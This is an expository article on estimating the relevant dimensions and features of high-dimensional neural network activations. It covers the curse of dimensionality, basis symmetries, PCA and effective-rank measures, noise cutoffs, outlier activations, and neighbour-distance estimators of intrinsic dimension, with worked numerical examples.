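# Finding the relevant scales and features in high-dimensional neural network representations

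## Why inputs and activations have so many degrees of freedom

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The network computes this function in stages called layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, which is the layer's representation of the input.

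If a network can label a photograph as a dog or continue a sentence in French, its representations must differ systematically between dogs and cats, or between French and English. Interpretability researchers look for those differences. They want to know which combinations of activations correspond to which properties of the input, and how much of the remaining detail they can ignore and still describe the network's behaviour correctly. The activations are unlabelled numbers, with no indication of what level of detail matters.

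### Counting the numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three colour values at each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Each number can change while the others stay fixed, so the photograph has 150,528 degrees of freedom. It corresponds to a point in a space with that many axes, where nearly all points correspond to images that look like television static.

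Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token strings. Real text contains almost none of them. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained networks with this vocabulary on about 8.9 billion tokens from the web, and a corpus of that size contains fewer than one in 10³⁷ of the possible strings.

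Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. The number of coordinates in the vector is the model's width, which is the ambient dimension of the representation. Meta's Llama 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 hidden numbers per token, or about 131 million for a text of a thousand tokens. This counts only the residual stream as it leaves each layer. The units inside the layers add several times as many numbers.

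Engineers choose the width of 4,096 rather than deriving it from the data. They make it large because larger models predict better and because the same vector format has to represent any text the model might process. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to the number of things that vary. It can be far too high, or too low, since networks appear to store more properties than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition).

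### Sparse samples and similar distances

Sampling points all over a space to learn how a network behaves there becomes impractical after only a few dimensions. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) gives an example with ten samples and four intervals on each axis. There is an average of 2.5 samples per cell on one axis, 0.625 on two, 0.156 on three, and 10/4^d on d axes. Even a grid with only "low" and "high" on each axis has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells in 4,096 dimensions, or about 10¹²³³, so any dataset would leave almost all of them empty.

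Richard Bellman called this kind of exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It applies to the size of networks as well as to the number of samples. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, counted the units a network needs to approximate any function of n variables with m bounded derivatives to within an error ε. With a single hidden layer, the count grows as ε^(−n/m), and no reasonable method does better if smoothness is all one knows about the function. But if the function is a tree of small functions that each combine only two quantities, a deep network with the same tree shape needs only on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units. For eight variables, one derivative and an error of 0.1, leaving out constants, that is 700 units instead of 100 million. The deep network can be this much smaller because the function has structure, and anyone trying to understand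 a trained network has to hope for some similar kind of structure.

High dimension also affects distances, which many methods use to decide which inputs a network represents as similar. If two points in d dimensions have coordinates drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance is then close to √(2d), and its standard deviation is close to 1 whatever d is. The standard deviation divided by the mean is therefore about 1/√(2d), which is roughly 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.07 in a hundred, and 0.011 in 4,096, where nearly every pair of points lies between 88 and 93 units apart. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that when coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the gap between the nearest and the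 farthest point, divided by the distance to the nearest, shrinks to zero as d grows. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) recounts that Beyer and colleagues described the practical consequence in 1999. A search for the nearest neighbour is unstable when all the data lie at almost the same distance, because there is little reason to return one point over another.

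Angles behave in the same way. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so two directions inside a network may be "nearly orthogonal" just by chance. Oskin warns that such angles are easy to overinterpret and compares them with matched random cases.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the lengths of residual-stream vectors, rather than the distances between them, in seven language models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192, using 40 prompts per model. For Gaussian vectors, the relative spread of lengths is also about 1/√(2d). The measured spread was 2.3% to 3.6%, roughly two to three times the Gaussian value. The spread for the base version of Llama 8B was 2.5%, which matches Gaussian vectors of about 800 dimensions rather than 4,096. The 800 figure is not an estimate of how many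 directions the model uses, because transformers' normalization steps rescale vectors to a standard size and so affect the lengths directly. Still, the vectors lie in a fairly thin shell and differ mostly in direction.

Distances in such spaces can still be useful, because the theorems assume independent coordinates. If a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud sits at any angle inside a 4,096-dimensional space, its pairwise distances are still those of ten dimensions, with a relative spread of about 0.22. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) makes this point about datasets in practical use, many of which have few independent directions and therefore show much less concentration. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that concentration is the wrong test, because neighbours can be correct even where noise dominates the distances. For example, suppose two groups of Gaussian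 points in 4,096 dimensions have centres 20 units apart. Distances within a group are about 90.5, distances between groups are about 92.7, and each varies by about 1. The two averages differ by little more than 2%, but that gap is twice the random variation, so a point's nearest neighbours will mostly come from its own group.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

A network's function does not determine its coordinate axes, which we have taken as given so far. Two networks can produce the same outputs even if every one of their activations differs.

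Suppose two hidden units have activations a and b, and the next layer computes 3a + b. Now replace them with units whose activations are p = a + b and q = a − b, and let the next layer compute 2p + q. The result is 3a + b again, for every input. In general, if one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies by W₂, then for any invertible matrix g

W₂W₁x = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x.

The hidden vector has changed from W₁x to gW₁x, and the next weights undo the change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries. Purely linear layers allow every invertible g, so there is no more reason to study a single coordinate in them than any mixture of coordinates.

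The curve that a unit applies to its sum removes most of this freedom. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of basis a later matrix can undo for each common curve. For ReLU, these are limited to reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The S-shaped logistic curve allows only reordering, while tanh also allows sign flips, as Zhao and colleagues note.

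Godfrey and colleagues transformed the weights of one layer in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reorderings with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. They also counted how many units of an image network matched concepts that people had labelled. Rotating the axes reduced this count when ReLU was applied to the layer's output, but not in networks without an activation function there. It is therefore defensible to look for meaning in individual units immediately after an elementwise activation function, and much less so elsewhere.

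The architecture of a transformer doesn't single out a basis for its residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one could change the stream's basis and adjust the matrices to match. Normalization limits these changes to rotations and reflections, which preserve length. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, commutes with any rotation, so rotating every matrix that touches the stream leaves the function exactly unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had done this to a model with 200 million parameters, and the change in its loss was tiny compared with the difference between training runs.

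In practice, however, the coordinates of that model were not interchangeable. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The group ruled out normalization and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its behavior depends on the axes used to store the weights. Small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent do not develop such coordinates, which supports this explanation. An extreme coordinate may therefore be a by-product of training rather than a sign of an important property.

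Two recent experiments show how freely a network's axes can be chosen. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a width of 512, trained from different random weights. The residual streams of any two copies differed by a rotation that statistical tests could not distinguish from a uniformly random one. A decomposition tool fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than using their average would, but after a single corrective rotation it worked almost as well as on its own model. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on models with more than ten billion parameters. Oskin chose a random basis before training 12-layer networks and added a penalty that favoured it. The networks learned to use that basis with no loss of quality.

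The choice of method depends on the kind of freedom. Rotations preserve distances and variances, so a ranking of residual-stream directions by variance is the same in every rotated copy of a model. General invertible changes preserve neither. Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Zhao and colleagues show that the query and key vectors in its original design allow any invertible change, so an engineer could make a chosen query direction a hundred times more variable without changing any output.

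### Reasons to expect fewer dimensions

The manifold hypothesis, by contrast, assumes that many high-dimensional datasets, such as images and text, lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*). A manifold is a possibly curved surface that looks flat up close. For example, if only the angle changes between photographs of a cup on a turntable, each picture has 150,528 numbers, but the angle determines them all, so the pictures trace a closed curve. If the height of the lamp also varies, the pictures form a two-dimensional surface. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent directions in which they vary near a typical point.

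If the hypothesis holds, the exponential growth depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient one. Four intervals along each of ten directions make about a million cells, a manageable number. Schulte and Rügamer report that many researchers attribute part of deep learning's success to this, but that the hypothesis is still debated. Token strings are separate points rather than a continuum, so for text the hypothesis concerns the shape these points form in a representation at a scale too coarse to show the gaps between them.

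A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems wrong for most data. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of handwritten digits, where there is no reason to expect an 8 to need as many numbers to describe it as a 1. The paper proposes a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. Its test for separateness uses the fact that a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. Many image generators apply a continuous function to a connected cloud of random numbers, so if the data has gaps, a single generator must produce some false pictures that bridge them. One generator per class should therefore do better.

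With the same computing budget, training a separate generator for each class often produced better images than training one generator on the whole dataset. On the MNIST digits, separate generators scored 13.5 on a measure of picture quality where lower is better, compared with 19.1 for a single generator and 23.7 for separate generators trained on a random split of the data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and few pictures in each, separate generators did markedly worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the shortage of data was the cause. On photographs of house numbers, the random split did about as well as the split by class. Estimated dimensions also differed between classes on five of the six datasets, though such estimates have their own biases. For several image collections, the evidence favours a union of manifolds over a single manifold, which would mean that no single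 number of dimensions suits a whole dataset.

### The senses of "feature" and "scale"

The word "feature" causes confusion in this field because it has several meanings. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use it both for a property of the data that a network can learn and for the component of the network that represents that property. For example, "this text is in French" is a feature of the data, while a direction in the residual stream along which French texts score high is a feature of the activations. Researchers also use the word for a unit that an analysis tool reports, such as an entry in a learned list of directions that responds to French text. These three need not match, since a network may ignore a property of its data, and a tool may report a unit that corresponds to only part of a property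 or to an artifact of the tool's settings.

"Scale" always refers to resolution, but to the resolution of quite different things.

| Kind of scale | What changes along it | Fine end | Coarse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | how many pixels or tokens a property covers | an edge, a comma | a whole scene, the topic of a document |
| Neighbourhood size | how far from a point one looks for similar points | the nearest neighbour | the entire dataset |
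| Eigenvalue | the strength of a direction, such as the variance of the data along it | weak directions | strong directions |
| Size of the description | how many units a tool may use | many narrow units | a few broad ones |
| Depth | position in the sequence of layers | early layers, on the usual view | late layers |

The directions with the most variance do not necessarily carry the long-range properties of a text, and the late layers do not necessarily hold the coarse ones. Greenspan and colleagues caution that the hierarchy a language model learns from text need not match the order of the eigenvalues. For example, the language of a document persists for thousands of tokens, while the part of speech changes with nearly every word, and either could account for a large share of the variance.

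### Coordinates, cutoff and observable

Replacing 4,096 numbers with a shorter description requires choosing coordinates and a cutoff. The coordinates are the quantities used in the description, such as single units, directions of high variance, distances to neighbours, or entries in a learned list. The cutoff is the point on a chosen scale beyond which to discard detail, for example everything after the hundredth direction. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish cutoffs that an analyst imposes from those that training may leave in the network, which might appear as a sudden drop in the eigenvalues. They want the analyst's cutoff to be consistent with any that the network has. Whether trained networks have clear cutoffs of this kind is an open question.

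The observable is the measurable quantity that the shorter description must preserve, to within some tolerance for error. It is easy to leave unstated, but different observables can lead to opposite conclusions. Oskin trained networks under a pressure that pushed every layer's activations towards the directions from which the model reads its prediction. Their scores on three standard measures of language ability stayed within the range of ordinary networks, but the effective number of dimensions in use in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14. Whether the training changed the networks much therefore depends on whether the observable is the test scores or the dimension count.

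Averaging over tokens can similarly hide a direction's importance. Suppose that discarding a direction does no harm except on one token in 10,000, where it raises the loss by 5 nats, enough to make the correct token about 150 times less probable. The average loss rises by 0.0005 nats, which is within almost any tolerance, but the direction must be kept if the observable is the model's behaviour on that token.

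## Ranking directions by variance: principal component analysis, from 1901

The oldest way to reduce the number of dimensions in a representation is to keep the directions along which it varies most. Karl Pearson published the idea in 1901 as a method for fitting lines and planes to clouds of points. Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s and named it principal component analysis (PCA). Applied to a neural network's representation, PCA replaces the original coordinates with new directions and ranks them by variance. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue, and only directions with eigenvalues above a chosen cutoff are kept.

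Suppose a researcher records n representations x₁, …, xₙ at one layer, each with d coordinates. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average representation x̄ from each one.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. It has d rows and d columns, and each entry measures how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv for some number λ. They are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. The eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, form the spectrum.
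4. Keep the first k eigenvectors, the principal components, and describe each representation by its k positions along them.

If two units each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. Projecting onto the first eigenvector reduces the two activations to one number, proportional to their sum, and keeps 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%.

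The average squared error of the shortened description is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and no other choice of k directions gives a smaller error. But this guarantee covers only the squared distance between a representation and its replacement, not the network's loss or output.

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small language model whose state is a single vector of 2,496 numbers. The mean of these state vectors is 58% as long as a typical one, so about a third of the squared length is a constant offset. Without the first step, centring, the top direction would mostly reflect this offset, which is the same for every text.

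### How many directions to keep

The usual rule is to keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90% or 99%, chosen by convention. Another approach looks for a visible gap or bend in the spectrum. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) does this for models that map images and captions into a shared space, and places the cutoff at the "knee" where the curve of log eigenvalues bends. Rescaling the vectors to the same length before the calculation hardly moved the cutoff.

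Some spectra have no such bend. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the eigenvalues of language-model representations roughly follow a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α). On such a curve, the eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor from the 10th direction to the 20th as from the 1,000th to the 2,000th, so the curve has no natural cutoff.

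One can also skip the cutoff and compute an effective number of directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when all d directions have equal variance. The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, and it has the same two extremes.

For the eigenvalues 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 20 and the sum of squares is 130, so the participation ratio is 400/130, or about 3.1. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 for each of the other five, which gives an entropy of 1.44 and an effective rank of about 4.2. There is also a clear gap after the second eigenvalue. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table compares these summaries with the values for the single-layer language model.

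| Summary | Eigenvalues 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Single-layer language model (width 2,496) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 40 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 | 398 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 4.2 | not reported |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 5 | 1,131 |
| Directions for 99% of variance | 7 | 2,099 |

The figures in the last column range from 40 to 2,099, although they all describe the same set of activations. They differ because each summary gives a different weight to the many small eigenvalues. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out, entropy is more sensitive to these than the participation ratio is. In the small example, the five eigenvalues of 1 contribute only 5 of the 130 in the sum of squares, but just over half of the entropy. A claim that a layer "uses 400 dimensions" therefore means little without the formula used to calculate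 the number.

### Comparing the spectrum with noise

A more principled cutoff compares the spectrum with what pure noise would produce. Noise with equal variance in every direction still gives unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample, because some directions vary more than others by chance. Marchenko and Pastur worked out the spread in 1967. For independent noise of variance σ², where c = d/n is the ratio of dimensions to samples, the eigenvalues of a large sample fill the interval from σ²(1 − √c)² to σ²(1 + √c)².

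With unit noise in 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 samples, c is 0.25 and √c is 0.5. The eigenvalues then run from 0.25 to 2.25, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. An eigenvalue clearly above 2.25 is evidence of structure. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to activations and also describes a limit on detection. A direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if its true variance, including noise, exceeds σ²(1 + √c). That threshold is 1.5 here, so a real direction with variance 1.4 would not be distinguishable from noise.

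In practice the noise variance is unknown. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) makes an initial estimate from the median eigenvalue, adjusts it until the theoretical curve best fits the histogram of eigenvalues, and uses the curve's upper edge as the cutoff. This works if most directions are noise.

The meaning of "noise" is unclear here, though. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same text, so a small eigenvalue reflects a small but reproducible difference between inputs. The edge also depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many samples, it drops from 2.25 to about 1.34 and the detection limit from 1.5 to about 1.16, although the network hasn't changed. The Marchenko–Pastur edge is therefore useful for avoiding reading structure into a small sample, but much less reliable for judging what the network ignores.

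Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a related difficulty in weight matrices rather than activations. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, most eigenvalues fitted the noise curve and a few large ones lay outside it. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum had a heavy tail, and no eigenvalue size cleanly separated signal from noise.

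### Measurements on trained networks

Early results on activations were encouraging. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) combined a variance cutoff with a method for comparing networks. They recorded two layers' activations on the same images and kept enough directions in each layer to explain 99% of its variance. They then applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, that are most strongly correlated across the images. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average correlation across pairs measures how similar the layers are. Invertible linear changes of coordinates don't affect the canonical correlation step, but they can change which directions the variance cutoff keeps.

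The group trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from different random weights. They then restricted a 512-unit layer to the top directions shared by the two networks, without retraining. With 25 directions, accuracy was nearly as high as with all 512. Matching that accuracy with random units or the most active units took far more dimensions. Even 100 units chosen to match the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than those directions, so the useful directions were spread over many units. Comparing layers at different times during training showed that layers near the input generally reached their final form first.

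Raghu and colleagues thought the low-variance directions were mostly noise, and the result fits that view. However, they ranked the directions by agreement between two networks as well as by variance. Also, a network that only has to separate ten classes may need few directions near its output, while a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of language models' final-layer representations during training, using the last token of each text. The models came from the OLMo-2 and Pythia families and had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. While the loss fell steadily, the effective rank collapsed, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. During the growth phase, the models' predictions came to match the statistics of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement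 on factual questions came during the later contraction. In a small linear model, the same sequence appeared when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. The contraction disappeared when either condition was removed.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, further training on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. The lower rank may reflect a narrower range of solutions, though Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

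Effective rank is also a common measure for weight matrices, where the results can differ from those for activations. *GRRR* (2026) compared weights before and after 42 such training stages and found their singular values almost unchanged. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches inputs along one of its special directions. The spread of activations can still change, because small changes in the directions of the weights can alter it without altering the singular values. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns the final representation into token scores. This effective rank helped predict performance but did not determine it.

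How dimensionality changes with depth is less settled. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that effective rank rises with depth, while the participation ratio follows a U shape. In five of its seven models, an estimate of local dimension based on neighbour distances fell as effective rank rose. Schulte and Rügamer, however, found that spectral entropy closely followed such estimates across layers.

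### Low variance, high importance

PCA ranks directions by how much they vary, but the network's later layers may weight them quite differently. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, *a* with variance 100 and *b* with variance 0.01, and the next layer computes 0*a* + 20*b*. PCA ranks *a* first because it accounts for 99.99% of the variance. The output's variance, 20² × 0.01 = 4, comes entirely from *b*, so keeping only the first component would lose the entire output.

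Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with two outputs, each reporting one of two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up discussion, reports that the easy property accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

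With only the top two principal components kept, a network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy property, but its output for the hard one was no better than chance until at least four components were kept. When the 2024 team trained networks on more easy properties, the hard one moved to even later components. To check that the network used the weaker signal, the team shifted the representation along the direction for the hard property. This flipped the network's output for that property and did not change its output for the easy one.

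The gap arose mainly because the networks learned the easy property first and because there are more ways to compute the hard one, which spreads its variance over more directions. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A property present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Variance therefore depends partly on the order of training and the mix of data, as well as on what the network computes. The bias isn't universal. One common type of image network gave more variance to shape than to colour in pictures of single objects, although it learned colour first, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard property.

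Li and colleagues tested large language models more directly. They either removed the directions with the most variance or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B normally scored 0.970. It scored 0.155 with only its top 10 directions and 0.308 with only its top 50. Removing the top 10 left the score at 0.966, and removing the top 50 left it at 0.970. So the top 50 directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. The experiment does not show that the smallest directions matter, because they were never removed on their own, and the top few hundred or thousand might have been enough.

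The smallest singular values of a weight matrix can matter a good deal. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero. Removing the largest values did the most damage. But in the matrices that expand and then shrink the representation inside each layer, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing intermediate groups. In BERT, an older language model, removing the smallest values after fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy.

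This is evidence against discarding small singular values in weights by default. It doesn't apply directly to activations, because a small singular value means that the matrix damps its input along some direction, and the incoming activations may still vary a lot along that direction.

### High variance from a few outliers

Variance can also overstate a direction's importance. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at particular tokens, often the first one in the text. These values, called massive activations, can be a thousand times the average, and they attract attention to the tokens where they occur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect in the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

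A direction with 97% of the variance keeps the participation ratio below 1/0.97², or about 1.06, however the remaining variance is spread over the other 767 directions in GPT-2. Such a direction also makes explained variance misleading. One description of Qwen's activations explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen stayed at 99.7%.

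Massive activations have a function. Delisle and Tan cite work in which deleting individual weights that produce them severely damaged a model. But they can be nearly the same for every text, so they reveal little about a text's content. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found another kind of outlier, coordinates in the last layer that favour frequent tokens, and these do not coincide with massive activations.

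*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found less extreme concentration, with the most variable coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average and at most 17% in any model. The two studies' figures don't contradict each other, because a coordinate is not the same as a principal component and the studies sampled different texts. But the figures do make it hard to interpret an effective rank without knowing which tokens went into it.

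Outliers also distort comparisons between inputs. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates accounted for most of the differences in similarity between token representations, though the models' behaviour did not depend mainly on them. Removing one of these coordinates often completely changed which pairs of tokens looked alike. The paper recommends standardizing each coordinate to the same variance before measuring similarity.

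### What PCA is still good for

PCA remains the best linear method for reconstructing activations with the smallest squared error, and it is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods. It always gives the same components for a given set of activations, apart from arbitrary signs and ties between equal eigenvalues. It also takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, where it can reveal changes that don't show up in the loss. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), for example, tracked a language model while retraining it on time series. The effective rank fell only moderately on the new data but collapsed on text, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model was forgetting language.

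PCA is also a practical way to find and isolate a dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed the first component before fitting a sparse autoencoder and added it back to the result, which made the autoencoder's most important units far more consistent between training runs. But to decide whether a direction matters to the network, researchers have to change or remove it and measure the effect on the output, however much variance it explains.

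## Counting dimensions from distances between neighbours, from 2004

PCA measures straight directions, so it overstates the dimension of curved data. The turntable photographs, for example, lie on a closed curve with one degree of freedom, but the curve bends through many pixel directions, so PCA may need dozens of components to reproduce it. Another family of methods estimates dimension from how quickly the number of data points around a given point grows with distance.

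On a sheet evenly covered with points, a circle of twice the radius contains four times as many points. In a solid block, a sphere of twice the radius contains eight times as many. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, so one can recover d by counting. The formal version is the pointwise dimension at x,

d(x) = lim_{r→0} log μ(B(x, r)) / log r,

where B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x and μ(B(x, r)) is the probability that a data point falls in it. If that probability is c·r^d, the fraction equals d + log c / log r, and the second term vanishes as r shrinks.

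The effect of c vanishes slowly as r shrinks. For a two-dimensional sheet with c = 3, the fraction is 1.76 at r = 0.01 and still only 1.92 at r = 0.000001. Practical estimators therefore compare two distances, which cancels c. One older method counts the pairs of points closer together than r, plots the logarithm of the count against log r and takes the slope as the dimension. The estimate can depend heavily on where the slope is measured. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) applies this method to 481 video frames of a rotating hand and gets a dimension of 3.9 from one straight stretch of the plot and 19.7 from another.

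### Estimators built from ratios of distances

Levina and Bickel proposed choosing the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. Let T₁, …, T_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, and suppose the density of points hardly changes out to T_k. The k − 1 closer neighbours then lie at random in a d-dimensional ball of radius T_k. Each has probability u^d of lying within a fraction u of that radius, which corresponds to a probability density of d·u^(d−1). With uᵢ = Tᵢ/T_k, the log-likelihood of the k − 1 ratios is

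ℓ(d) = (k − 1) log d + (d − 1) Σ log uᵢ.

Its derivative, (k − 1)/d + Σ log uᵢ, is zero at

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over i = 1, …, k − 1.

The density of points cancels out, so the estimate depends only on ratios of distances. An estimate at a single point is noisy. Its variance is about d²/(k − 3), so with 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4. Levina and Bickel averaged over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20, and estimated a dimension of 2.1 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions and 3.1 for the rotating hand.

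The assumption of constant density is easier to satisfy over a smaller neighbourhood. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from a point to its first and second neighbours. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume ωr₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). For evenly scattered points, these volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, so the shell's volume exceeds t times the ball's with probability 1/(1 + t). The shell's volume divided by the ball's is (r₂/r₁)^d − 1. Setting t = m^d − 1 shows that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d).

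It follows that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d, so the estimate is

d̂ = 1 / (mean of log(r₂/r₁) over all points).

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first. A mean of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2. Averaging before inverting matters because 1/log(r₂/r₁) at single points has no finite average. Instead of averaging, Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest tenth. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, leaving these out raised the estimate from 6 to 22.

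Gride generalizes this to any pair of neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, worked out how the ratio of the n₂-th to the n₁-th neighbour distance varies for each d, and the estimator picks the d that fits best. The usual choice is n₂ = 2n₁. The larger ball then contains twice as many neighbours, so its volume is about twice as large and

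d ≈ log 2 / log(r_{n₂}/r_{n₁}).

If the 128th neighbour is 3.5% farther away than the 64th, the dimension is again about 20. The neighbourhood size can now vary without dropping any data points.

### Noise, elongation and too few points

Denti and colleagues tested the estimators on 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions. The spiral's true dimension is 1, because a single number determines a point's position along it, but they added random noise to all three coordinates.

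| Neighbours compared | Points kept | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 5,000 | 2.99 |
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 50 | 3.54 |
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 5 | 1.71 |
| 2nd and 4th | 5,000 | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 5,000 | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 5,000 | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 5,000 | 1.00 |

The noise fills all three dimensions close up, but the points look like a curve from farther out. Discarding points also widens the neighbourhood, but the estimate from five points has a confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4.

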